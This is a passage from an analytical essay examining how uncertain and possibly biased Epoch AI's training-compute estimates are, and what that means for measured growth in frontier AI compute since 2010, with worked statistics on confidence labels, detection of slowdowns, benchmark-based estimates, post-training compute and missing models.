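The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the 4x and 5x lines, and Epoch took this as evidence that those rates describe recent growth accurately. But Epoch had fitted the rates to data that included both models, so the test is partly circular. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between rates of 3.2x and 6.9x, which give forecasts for Gemini Ultra that differ by a factor of about fifteen. Epoch acknowledged that a projection made then would have been much more uncertain, though still reasonably consistent with the two models.

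The other weakness is that the test compares a forecast with estimates, because OpenAI and Google did not publish the compute for these models. Gemini Ultra's estimate is labelled Speculative, which means the true value could be anywhere from 1.6e24 to 1.6e27 FLOP. Epoch's central estimate would have been the same whether growth since GPT-3 had been as low as 1.6x a year or as high as 11x. GPT-4 is a better target because the notes in *Compute-intensive models* give it a narrower interval, 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, which implies growth of between 3.3x and 5.9x a year. That is useful evidence if the secondhand reports behind the interval are right.

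The way analysts make an estimate may also bias it towards the trend. When a developer does not report how many chips it used or for how long, Epoch AI may fill the gap by comparing the run with typical training runs. This is sensible for a single entry, but it makes unusually large or small runs look more ordinary, so a test of whether models follow the trend becomes too easy to pass. Nobody outside Epoch can tell how much this affected the estimate for Gemini Ultra, which used both benchmark scores and guesses about hardware.

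Results for better-documented models are more mixed. Epoch noted that PaLM, which Google released in April 2022, was close to the extrapolated line. But at 2.5e24 FLOP, it was below the lines for both 4x and 5x annual growth, which had reached about 4e24 and 6e24. Growth from GPT-3 to PaLM was only about 3.1x a year. To return to the trend, the record had to rise more than eightfold in the eleven months between PaLM and GPT-4, just as OpenAI stopped publishing the details. It may well have risen that much. A single model is also weak evidence, and Google's FLAN 137B, which Epoch lists at 2.0e24 FLOP in September 2021, falls between the two lines.

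Grok-3 is a fairer test than GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra because xAI released it in February 2025, nine months after Epoch AI had settled on 4–5x. By then the 4x and 5x lines had reached about 2e26 and 6e26 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 is between them, at 3.5e26. If that estimate is off by a factor of three, as its Confident label allows, growth since GPT-3 was still between 3.5x and 5.7x a year. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the trend continued after disclosure declined. However, it is an average over nearly five years, so it is weak evidence of how growth varied within that period.

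It also stops in 2025. Extended to November 2026, the lines reach roughly 2e27 and 1e28 FLOP, but the largest run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5e26 FLOP. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend or the database is missing them.

### How few models set the recent slope

The sceptics' most direct evidence is Epoch AI's growth estimate for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, which was 4.4x a year with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Over those 27 months, compute would have grown by a factor of 2.5 at the bottom of that range and about 260 at the top. Epoch described the result as consistent with its earlier estimate and said this suggested that the trend had held, but the result was also consistent with growth having halved or doubled.

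The interval is so wide mainly because notable models vary enormously in training compute, even within a single year. For 2023, Epoch's later list runs from PeptideBERT, a small biology model, at 4.9e16 FLOP, to Gemini Ultra at 5e25, a billion times more. With that much scatter, two years of data would give an imprecise slope even if every developer published its compute. Frontier models vary much less, so a fit to them over the same period should be more precise. But there are fewer of them, and they are the models whose compute Epoch most often has to guess.

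In the appendix, Epoch let the trend line for all notable models bend once, with at least ten models on either side of the bend. The bend could fall anywhere from November 2013 to October 2023, and growth after it could be anywhere from 3.9x to 107,494x a year. The upper figure is not credible, because it arises when a resample places the bend a few months before the end of the data, so that a handful of models determine the slope. But it does show that these data are not enough to determine whether growth changed in the final year or two, and Epoch said it could not rule out an acceleration.

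The growth estimate also depends on how an analyst defines the frontier. Epoch's 2022 paper identified large models by how far they stood above the average for their time. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. The top-ten definition gives 5.3x, with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The intervals do not come close to overlapping because the bootstrap varies the sample but keeps the definition fixed. Epoch preferred the top-ten definition because it is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and closer to what people mean by the frontier. Still, the estimates that stay stable from the top five to the top twenty all use variants of that one definition.

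### The AlphaGo outliers

The slowdown around 2018 depends partly on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind described in 2017. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and in the 2024 study they stood far above other models of the time. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit, because they made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. It also tried letting the line jump at the break as well as change slope. This gives four versions of growth since the slowdown:

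| Shape of the fit | With the two AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bend only | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Jump and bend | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Two models out of dozens can therefore change the recent growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Over five years, the higher rate gives growth of about 1,300-fold and the lower rate about 400-fold. Epoch warned that the result was sensitive to these choices and said it was not confident in its interpretation.

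The problem is a little smaller than the study's main text suggests, because the best-fitting versions give almost the same growth rate with and without the AlphaGo models. With those models included, the version with a jump gives 4.4x and, by the scores in the appendix, fits better than the 3.3x version listed in the main text as the best fit. Without them, the best-scoring version gives 4.2x.

Epoch AI has since revised its figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. In its 2022 data, AlphaGo Zero was the largest training run until August 2021, above GPT-3. In the list that runs to September 2025, AlphaGo Zero is at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20, and GPT-3's figure is nearly 500 times AlphaGo Zero's. With these values, the two would rank fifth and tenth among the listed models released by then and would no longer be outliers. Epoch's changelog does not mention the revision.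 Epoch may have stopped counting the simulated games, which would change what the estimate measures rather than correct a mistake. Either way, the revision is far larger than the factor of 31 that even a Speculative label allows.

A revision like this can undermine an argument about growth years later. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that growth had since slowed severely. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. By the estimates available then, GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which suggested almost no progress in two and a half years. With Epoch's revised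 figures, that comparison no longer shows a stall. Lyzhov's conclusion may still be right, because GPT-3 used about 47 times as much compute as GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, or growth of only 2.9x a year.

In *Scaling AI* (2023), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also found a slowdown, beginning after about 2017, among models within 10% of the previous record. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* interprets this as slowing demand for the largest models, which are expensive to train and run and bring diminishing returns. Epoch also found a slowdown the following year, but this does not independently confirm Lohn's result, because Lohn used Epoch's data. Epoch considers Lohn's definition of the frontier more sensitive to outliers than its own.

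### One database behind several charts

The same dependence affects the evidence that the trend has held. Epoch, the AI Index and Our World in Data show similar curves because all three use Epoch's data. The AI Index takes its data on notable models from a copy of Epoch's database, and Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on long-run global trends, republishes Epoch's figures. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is too high, all three charts are too high at that point. Epoch and the AI Index are also linked through *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which has authors from both Epoch AI and Stanford, the AI Index's publisher.

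Sharing the data has some value because other users may catch typing errors or check a fit. But they cannot show that the underlying estimates are wrong, since they have no other estimates to compare them with. Even within Epoch's data, some of the most influential estimates have changed. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4e25 FLOP to 2.1e26 in the list to September 2025, while the estimate for Grok-3 fell from 4.6e26 to 3.5e26. These are two of the three largest models on that list, and the third is Grok 4, whose estimate is labelled Speculative.

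### Where the two views part

The first disagreement is about how much independent error affects the growth estimate. This error differs from entry to entry, so much of it cancels in an average over many models. Defenders of the estimate can argue that even a tenfold mistake in one entry barely changes the slope of a line that rises 10,000-fold. Sceptics answer that such mistakes matter much more when the fit covers two years and a dozen or so frontier models. Settling this requires a calculation that uses the labelled ranges, because Epoch's published fits treat every recorded figure as exact.

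The two cases also differ on whether the errors and gaps are mostly in one direction. In the notes to its later fit, Epoch AI says it assumes that its estimates are unbiased and that measurement noise does not substantially invalidate the findings. But adding models to the database does not shrink an error they share. If analysts underestimated the compute of most closed models by a similar factor, or if the models missing since 2025 were mostly the largest, the fitted slope could be wrong even with a narrow uncertainty interval.

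Finally, the two sides disagree about whether other data can replace the missing figures. Chip sales and company spending can be estimated without developers disclosing details of any particular training run. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Its overview page *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. These current rates are all below 5x, but developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for as long as developers keep increasing those runs' share of their hardware or their length.

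## How far independent error widens the interval

Independent error partly cancels when an analyst fits a line through many models. The remaining error depends on the size of the error in a typical entry, the number of models and the number of years they cover. An analyst can use Epoch's confidence labels to roughly estimate the size of the error in an entry, then calculate its effect on the growth rate.

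### From a label to a standard deviation

Epoch AI defines each label by a 90% range. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so dividing half the width of that range by 1.645 gives the standard deviation, the usual measure of the size of an error. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.5 / 1.645 = 0.30 OOM for Confident, 1 / 1.645 = 0.61 OOM for Likely, and 1.5 / 1.645 = 0.91 OOM for Speculative.

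This conversion assumes that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, but Epoch specifies only the range. It can also overstate the error in individual entries. Meta published the total for Llama 3.1 405B, so that figure should be almost exact, but it has the same label as an estimate that could be off by a factor of three. For GPT-4, the interval in the analysts' notes corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22 OOM, well below the 0.61 that its current label implies.

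### From one entry to the slope

Even with perfect records, models would not sit exactly on a line, because developers train models of different sizes at the same time. Estimation error adds to this real scatter. If the two are unrelated, they combine through their squares:

s = √(real scatter² + estimation error²)

Real scatter of 0.3 OOM and estimation error of 0.3 OOM therefore make a combined scatter of about 0.42 OOM, not 0.6. For n models spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the slope is

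standard error = √(12/n) × s / T

The 12 appears because dates spread evenly over T years have a variance of T²/12. The 90% interval for the slope extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

This example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose frontier compute really grows 5x a year, a slope of 0.699 OOM, and an analyst has 20 models spread over three years. Real scatter is 0.3 OOM, so a typical model is within a factor of two of the trend. If every entry is Confident, the combined scatter is √(0.30² + 0.304²) = 0.427 OOM, and the standard error of the slope is √(12/20) × 0.427 / 3 = 0.110 OOM a year. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.181, so the slope's interval runs from 0.518 to 0.880, or growth of 3.3x to 7.6x a year.

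| All 20 entries are | Error per entry (OOM) | Combined scatter (OOM) | Standard error of slope (OOM a year) | 90% interval for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.30 | 0.077 | 3.7x to 6.7x |
| Confident | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.110 | 3.3x to 7.6x |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.175 | 2.6x to 9.7x |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.248 | 2.0x to 12.8x |

Even with full disclosure, twenty exact figures spread over three years would only place growth between 3.7x and 6.7x a year. Replacing them with Confident estimates widens that interval slightly, while Speculative estimates widen it far more. At the bottom of the Speculative interval, compute would have risen about 7.5-fold in three years, and at the top about 2,000-fold.

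Real datasets contain a mixture of confidence labels. If the 20 entries had the same mixture as the 20 models at or above 1e25 FLOP in the early-2025 copy of Epoch's data, the example's interval would be 2.3x to 10.8x. This assumes that the labels are spread evenly over the three years and treats Unknown entries as Speculative.

These intervals are slightly too narrow for practical use, because an analyst with 20 models has to estimate the scatter from those same models. Allowing for that raises the multiplier from 1.645 to about 1.73, which widens each interval by roughly 5% on the logarithmic scale.

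### Why a longer record helps more than extra models

With 60 Speculative models over six years instead of 20 over three, the interval narrows to between 3.8x and 6.6x, which is about as wide as the interval from 20 exact figures over three years.

Most of the improvement comes from the extra years. Sixty Speculative models over the original three years would give 2.9x to 8.6x, while twenty over six years would give 3.1x to 8.0x. Doubling the length of the record narrows the interval more than tripling the number of models because the formula takes the square root of the number of models but not of the number of years.

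An error in one model's compute estimate changes the fitted growth rate less when the data cover a longer period. A longer period also includes more models. If developers release models at a steady pace, doubling the period cuts the standard error of the growth rate by a factor of 2.8. Achieving the same reduction within the original three years would take eight times as many frontier models, and that many don't exist.

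Costa found something similar when checking whether results from an old version of a benchmark could be converted to a new one. With only seven systems scored on both versions of METR's time-horizon test, the comparison could reliably detect a slope that differed from one by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. Costa notes that choosing systems from across the whole range of old scores could change that number considerably. In compute trends, the range of dates plays the same role as the range of scores.

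A growth rate estimated from a handful of models is imprecise, even when the models span several years. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it got growth of 10.9x a year with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x, and called the trend "incredibly noisy".

So independent error is a weak objection to the growth rate since 2010, or even since 2020. But a long record gives only an average over the whole period, so a six-year fit would barely change if growth had halved eighteen months ago.

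### Whether a slowdown would show

To look for a recent change, an analyst can fit separate lines to two adjacent periods and compare their slopes. Suppose each period lasts three years and has 20 models, with the same real scatter as before. The analyst announces a slowdown only if the slope has dropped by so much that steady growth would produce such a drop no more than 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 5% test. A common standard for a useful test is 80% power, meaning that it would catch a real slowdown four times out of five. The smallest change that meets this standard is

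(1.645 + 0.842) × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two slopes. The 1.645 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 raises the detection rate to 80%.

With Confident entries in both periods, the two standard errors of 0.110 combine to 0.156, and the smallest detectable change is 0.388 OOM a year. A slowdown from 5x a year would therefore be detectable only if growth fell to about 2x a year. The table gives the thresholds for other combinations and for accelerations.

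| Earlier period | Later period | Growth must fall from 5x to | Or rise from 5x to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 2.7x | 9.4x |
| Confident | Confident | 2.0x | 12x |
| Confident | Likely | 1.5x | 16x |
| Confident | Speculative | 1.1x | 24x |

The last row is closest to what has happened at the frontier, where training compute was once well documented and now has to be inferred. In that case, the test would be reliable only if growth almost stopped or accelerated by an equally large amount, to a rate at which compute rose more than 13,000-fold in three years.

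The test could still detect smaller changes by luck. If growth halved from 5x to 2.5x, it would detect the change 61% of the time with all entries Confident, but only 30% of the time with the later entries Speculative. Failing to find a slowdown in such data is therefore weak evidence that growth has not slowed. At the same pace of releases, reliably detecting a halving would take about 3.6 years of data on each side of the change with Confident entries, and about 5.1 years with Speculative entries on the later side.

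Better records of the past make little difference. Even if the analyst knew that earlier growth was exactly 5x, growth in a Speculative later period would still have to fall to about 1.2x for the slowdown to be detectable. Fitting one line with a bend, as Epoch did in 2024, doesn't help either. The threshold is the same as for two separate lines when both periods are equally noisy and the analyst knows the date of the bend. If the date is unknown, the analyst has to search for it, which makes a bend more likely to appear by chance and a convincing result harder to get.

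### What the bootstrap already counts

Epoch's published intervals mostly account for independent estimation error, even though its bootstrap keeps each recorded figure fixed. An overestimate tends to put a model's point above the fitted line, and an underestimate tends to put it below. Each resample repeats some points and leaves out others, so the fitted slope varies from one resample to the next. The bootstrap therefore measures the effect of all the scatter in the recorded figures, whether it comes from real differences between models or from errors in the estimates.

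The scatter in the recorded values already includes label error, so adding that error again would count it twice. The worked example avoids this because it starts from an assumed scatter in the true values.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues added random error to estimates that already contained error. In each of 1,000 resamples, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between one half and two. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found when they applied two estimation methods to the same few papers. The multiplier has a standard deviation of about 0.17 OOM, so counting error twice had little effect on the interval. If the recorded figures already scatter by 0.7 OOM, adding an independent 0.17 OOM raises the total to 0.72 OOM and widens the interval by 3%. Adding the 0.91 OOM of a Speculative label instead would widen it by 64%, so anyone who updates the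 2022 method with today's labels could greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

Epoch AI's 2024 study lets us estimate how much the recorded figures scatter around the trend. Epoch repeatedly fitted its trend to nine tenths of the models and checked how well the fit predicted the rest. For frontier models without the two AlphaGo outliers, the mean squared error was 0.53 for a straight line and 0.51 for a line with a bend. The study does not give the base of the logarithms. If it is base 10, the typical miss would be about 0.7 OOM, or a factor of five. If the logarithms are natural, it would be about 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two.

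Epoch's other results fit base-10 logarithms much better than natural ones. The mean squared error for all notable models was 3.27, so the typical miss was 1.8 OOM if the logarithms are base 10, or 0.8 OOM if they are natural. Solving the slope formula for scatter, using Epoch's interval for those 333 models over 14 years, gives about 2.3 OOM. The true value should be somewhat lower, because the formula assumes the models are spread evenly over time, but they cluster in the later years.

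If frontier models scatter by 0.7 OOM, the worked example's interval for the best-documented data is too narrow. Twenty models over three years would give an interval of 2.5x to 9.9x a year, close to the row for Likely entries. With that scatter in both periods, the test could reliably detect a slowdown only if growth fell from 5x to about 1.2x a year. Much of the scatter may come from real differences between models, since those in the top ten can differ widely in size. In that case, better disclosure would remove only part of it. The 0.7 is also an average since 2010, so recent models may scatter less around the trend line.

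The same figure suggests that Epoch AI's headline interval already allows for independent error. Sixty models over six years with a scatter of 0.7 OOM would give an interval of 4.1x to 6.1x, close to Epoch AI's 4x to 6x for frontier language models since 2020. The match depends on a guess about how many models went into the fit, but the published interval shows no obvious sign of leaving out a large independent error.

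The bootstrap does not work properly when analysts use the expected trend to make their estimates. If an analyst knows nothing about a model's training run and enters the value that the trend predicts for its release date, the point lands on the line and adds no scatter, so it looks like good data even though the true value could be ten times higher or lower.

Suppose ten of the 20 models in the example have exact figures and the analyst fills in the other ten from a 5x trend. The ten exact figures alone give an interval of 3.3x to 7.6x. Including the ten guesses narrows the calculated interval to between 4.1x and 6.2x, although the guesses contain no information about growth. Epoch's analysts compare undocumented runs with typical ones rather than simply copying values from the trend. This has a milder version of the same effect, and nobody can calculate its size from the database.

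Nor can the bootstrap detect shared error, which moves many points together and so need not leave any scatter at all.

### Weighting and dropping entries by label

A fit that gives a guess about Grok 4 the same weight as Meta's published figure for Llama 3.1 405B uses the data inefficiently. The standard remedy is to weight each entry by one divided by its variance, which is the square of its combined scatter. In the worked example, where real scatter is 0.3 OOM, a Speculative entry gets about a fifth of the weight of a Confident one. Weights based on the labels alone, ignoring real scatter, would give it only a ninth.

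Confidence labels matter less when models' actual compute varies more around the trend. Notable models lie 1.8 OOM from the trend on average, so a Speculative entry should get about four fifths of the weight of a Confident one, and weighting would hardly change the result. Weighting is more useful for frontier models, which vary less.

Dropping the Speculative entries is simpler, but whether this works depends on when those models came out. The next table uses the earlier example of 20 models over three years, now with ten Confident and ten Speculative entries.

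| Treatment | Labels mixed throughout | Speculative entries all in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all, with equal weights | 2.4x to 10.3x | 2.4x to 10.3x |
| Weight by label | 2.9x to 8.6x | 2.6x to 9.7x |
| Drop Speculative entries | 2.8x to 9.0x | 1.5x to 16.3x |

When the labels are evenly mixed, dropping the Speculative entries is better than treating all entries equally, and nearly as good as weighting them. But if the Speculative entries are all recent, dropping them halves the length of the record. The interval becomes much wider and describes only the first eighteen months, leaving the analyst with no evidence on recent growth.

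These intervals also assume that the dropped models were no larger or smaller for their date than the remaining ones. This is doubtful at the frontier, where some of the largest models are labeled Speculative. Suppose the remaining models in the second half of the three years fall a factor of three below the trend, because the developers of the largest models published too little. The fitted growth rate would drop from 5x to about 2.9x a year, and the bootstrap would not reveal the bias. Weighting by label reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the largest models still have less influence on the fit.

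Excluding models labelled Speculative from Epoch's early 2025 data would have removed GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the two models that held the training-compute record from March 2023 until Grok-3 in February 2025. A later copy of the data labels GPT-4 Likely, so the same filter would keep it, even though its compute estimate has not changed. A growth rate should not depend on that change of label.

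Costa argues that missing compute figures are not missing at random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. Dropping entries by confidence label creates gaps with the same pattern. The fit then measures growth among well-documented models rather than growth at the frontier.

The labels are also imprecise weights, because a vague token count can lower the label on a good compute figure. Analysts can filter more precisely with Epoch's field for the estimation method. Epoch AI recommends using it to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores from any study of how compute affects those scores, since the reasoning would otherwise be circular. For growth rates, an analyst could fit the line with and without these estimates and see whether the slope changes.

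No published study appears to compare compute growth rates by confidence label. Epoch AI's 2024 study does not break down any of its fits by label. An analyst could easily make the comparison from the public file, but would need to choose the top ten models before dropping any Speculative entries, so that smaller models could not fill the gaps.

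## Errors that lean one way, and models that are missing

A shared error distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time. If Epoch's analysts had overestimated the compute of every model since 2020 by a factor of three, the measured growth rate would still be right. It would be wrong if the error were small for older models and large for recent ones. That is a real possibility at the frontier, because developers published many of the older figures, while analysts had to infer most of the recent ones.

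### What a growing error does to the slope

Suppose the estimates are accurate at the start of a period of T years, and the overestimate then grows steadily until the latest figures are k times too high. On the logarithmic scale this adds log₁₀(k) / T to the slope, so

measured rate = true rate × k^(1/T)

If estimates drift from accurate to three times too high over three years, measured annual growth is inflated by a factor of 1.44, the cube root of three. True growth of about 3.5x a year would then look like 5x. If estimates instead drift to three times too low, true growth of about 7.2x a year would look like 5x. Epoch's Confident label allows errors of 3x, so either drift could happen even if every label were correct.

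The table gives the true growth rate behind a measured 5x for other errors.

| Error by the end of the period | Three years, figures too high | Three years, figures too low | Six years, figures too high | Six years, figures too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.0x | 6.3x | 4.5x | 5.6x |
| 3x | 3.5x | 7.2x | 4.2x | 6.0x |
| 5x | 2.9x | 8.5x | 3.8x | 6.5x |
| 10x | 2.3x | 10.8x | 3.4x | 7.3x |

A six-year fit is fairly robust to drift in the errors. If the errors drift by 3x over the six years, the true growth rate is between 4.2x and 6.0x per year, a range about as wide as Epoch's published interval. The six-year result is the same if all the drift happens in the last three years, but the annual growth rate measured over those three years is then off by a factor of 1.44.

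A sudden error distorts measured growth more than a gradual one. If the figures become three times too high halfway through a three-year period and stay that way, growth measured at 5x would really be only 2.9x. A switch from published figures to inferred ones could cause such an error if the new method is biased in one direction.

### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Epoch's benchmark method estimates a closed model's training compute from its scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. Anything that raises scores without extra training compute therefore makes the estimate too high.

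When training compute is estimated from a benchmark score, a small change in score can change the estimate a lot. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that above 1e24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. So if a developer gains six points by choosing better data or improving its training method, an estimate based on that relationship will be about 3.2 times the compute the model used. Denain also points out that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 do better than older ones for their compute.

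Distillation causes the same error. A developer trains a large model, then trains a smaller one on its outputs, and the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. Estimates based on the smaller model's scores would therefore be much too high. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has denied that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet involved any larger or more expensive model, which removes this concern for one entry. Epoch's list has no such statement for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

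If closed models were always more efficient than the calibration models by the same factor, the overestimate would not affect the growth rate. But a curve fitted in 2024 becomes more out of date with each later model. Suppose the compute needed for a given score halves every year. The curve would then overestimate compute by a factor of two for a model released one year after the calibration models, and by a factor of four for one released two years after. A trend fitted entirely to such estimates would show double the true annual growth factor.

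Epoch's own check on models of known compute leans slightly towards overestimates, though that could easily be chance. Five of the seven results it lists are too high, and the average overestimate across all seven is about 1.4x. The result for Llama 3 405B also depended heavily on the calibration set. It was too low when Epoch left out only that model, and too high, at 4.6e25 FLOP, when Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family.

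GPT-4.5 may be a case where the method underestimated training compute rather than overestimating it. Epoch's benchmark figure was 6.4e25 FLOP, about three times its estimate for GPT-4. But the web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, also assumes ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend across eight Llama 3 models would predict. Ten times GPT-4 is 2.1e26 FLOP, the value that Epoch later adopted. If that is right, the benchmark estimate was more than three times too low. One possible reason is that Epoch had calibrated its curves on unusually efficient models, so the estimate for a less efficient model would be too low.

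Estimates for GPT-4o vary even more. The database's benchmark figure is 3.8e25 FLOP. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used an 80% range of 1e25 to 5e25, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2.2e25. In the forum essay *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Nesov reasons from the hardware available in late 2023 and early 2024, and his numbers imply about 2e26. The database figure lies between these last two estimates, which differ by a factor of about nine, so it could be too high or too low.

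Better ways of combining benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale, so analysts can compare models that were never evaluated on the same test. Its framework does not assume any relationship between compute and performance. To estimate compute from that scale, an analyst would have to assume one, and would face the same problem with improving efficiency.

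### Hardware assumptions carried forward

When Epoch AI fills in missing hardware details from comparable models, its estimates could share an error if the whole industry changes its practice before Epoch updates its assumptions.

Training time is the clearest example. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, it grew about 1.5x a year among the frontier models with enough data, so an analyst who used the training time of a model two years older would underestimate compute by a factor of about 2.3. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but its later analysis had durations for only 38 leading language models. If runs stopped getting longer and analysts kept assuming that they were still lengthening, they would overestimate compute instead.

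Assuming the wrong generation of chip would matter about as much. According to the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an Nvidia H100 performs about three times as many 16-bit operations per second as the older A100, and chips in the newer GB200 racks perform 2.5 times as many as the H100. Analysts will underestimate compute if they assume older chips than the developer used, and overestimate it if they assume that a developer trained on its newest chips when it used older ones.

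A move to lower numerical precision would also make estimates too low. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and Epoch counts both equally. In the comments on Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Nesov argues that leading developers now probably pretrain mostly in 8-bit. If he is right, an analyst who still assumes 16-bit arithmetic would record about half the operations.

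Falling utilization could push estimates the other way. According to Tootoonchian, OpenAI could not get enough computing power for GPT-4.5 in one cluster and had to spread the training over several. Coordinating more chips across more sites may leave them idle more often. If utilization fell from 50% to 30% over three years and analysts kept assuming 50%, recent figures would be 1.7x too high, and true growth of 4.2x a year would look like 5x.

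There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel exactly, and no strong reason to expect them all to point the same way. If a developer discloses only the size of its cluster, an estimate of its training compute can contain several of these errors at once.

### Compute spent after pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that follows, and it increasingly includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems and receives rewards for successful attempts. Until recently, analysts could ignore post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training.

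Epoch AI's documentation is unclear about where post-training compute belongs. Its guide to the fields defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but its estimation guide assigns fine-tuning compute to a separate column, which has entries for only 260 of 3,731 models. The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out reinforcement learning if the token count covers only pretraining. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* adds that "reasoning training" has no precise definition, and that it is not always clear which parts an estimate includes.

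The omission was probably still small in 2025. The Decoder puts typical reasoning phases at 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP, and Nvidia's published details for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, about 140,000 H100-hours, work out to roughly 1e23 FLOP. Even 1e24 FLOP is only 0.2% of Epoch's training-compute figure for Grok 4.

But RL compute was growing very fast. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that RL compute might catch up with the largest total training budgets within a year if it kept increasing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then have to slow to the overall rate of about 4x a year.

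*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in small-scale experiments that the best division of a fixed compute budget gave RL about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are about a thousand times larger, so these shares are only a rough guide to how large RL's share might become. If the share at the frontier rose from 1% to 28% over three years and the database missed all of it, true growth of about 5.6x a year would be measured as 5x. If RL instead reached half the total, the same measured growth would correspond to a true rate of 6.3x.

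This error probably has a limit. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could increase RL compute so much only because they started from so little, and that such increases will soon become impractical. Once RL's share of training compute stops rising, leaving it out will lower estimates by a constant factor and no longer affect the measured growth rate.

Estimating these models' compute from benchmark scores would produce a larger error in the opposite direction. Epoch estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it calls the figure rough. A benchmark curve fitted to older models could therefore overstate a reasoning model's compute about tenfold, so leaving the field blank was sensible.

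Training compute is harder to define when a model is trained on synthetic data. If a large model generates the training text for a small one, the small model's compute could include or exclude the compute used to train the large model. Epoch raises this question but doesn't settle it. The choice of definition could change the small model's figure severalfold.

### Which models go missing

Training-compute values seem to be what statisticians call "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and belong to a few competing companies, several of which no longer publish the details. Smaller models more often come from developers that release their weights and a technical paper.

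Some gaps in recent data are only delays. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, left 2024 out of their fit because entries in Epoch's database lag behind releases by a few months. Analysts fill these gaps as they catch up, but a gap caused by secrecy may be permanent.

The effect on measured growth depends on which models are missing. Suppose three of the ten largest recent models have no compute estimates, and the models that take their places are each ten times smaller. The log-scale average of the ten then falls by 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two. If this gap develops over three years, true growth of 6.3x a year is measured as 5x.

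Omitting smaller closed models does not have this effect, because a model below the cut-off is not part of the frontier fit. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 1e25 FLOP, so the frontier rate would hardly change if all three were missing. But in a fit to all notable models, omitting recent models that fall below the trend line would make growth look too fast.

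Missing compute estimates also affect counts of large models. Epoch AI extrapolated its trend to about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts only models whose compute it can estimate. A lower count could mean that developers trained fewer large models than projected, or that they trained as many but disclosed less about them.

### The parameter plateau

Missing models can make growth appear to slow. Stanford HAI reports that published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but adds that missing data probably hides real growth.

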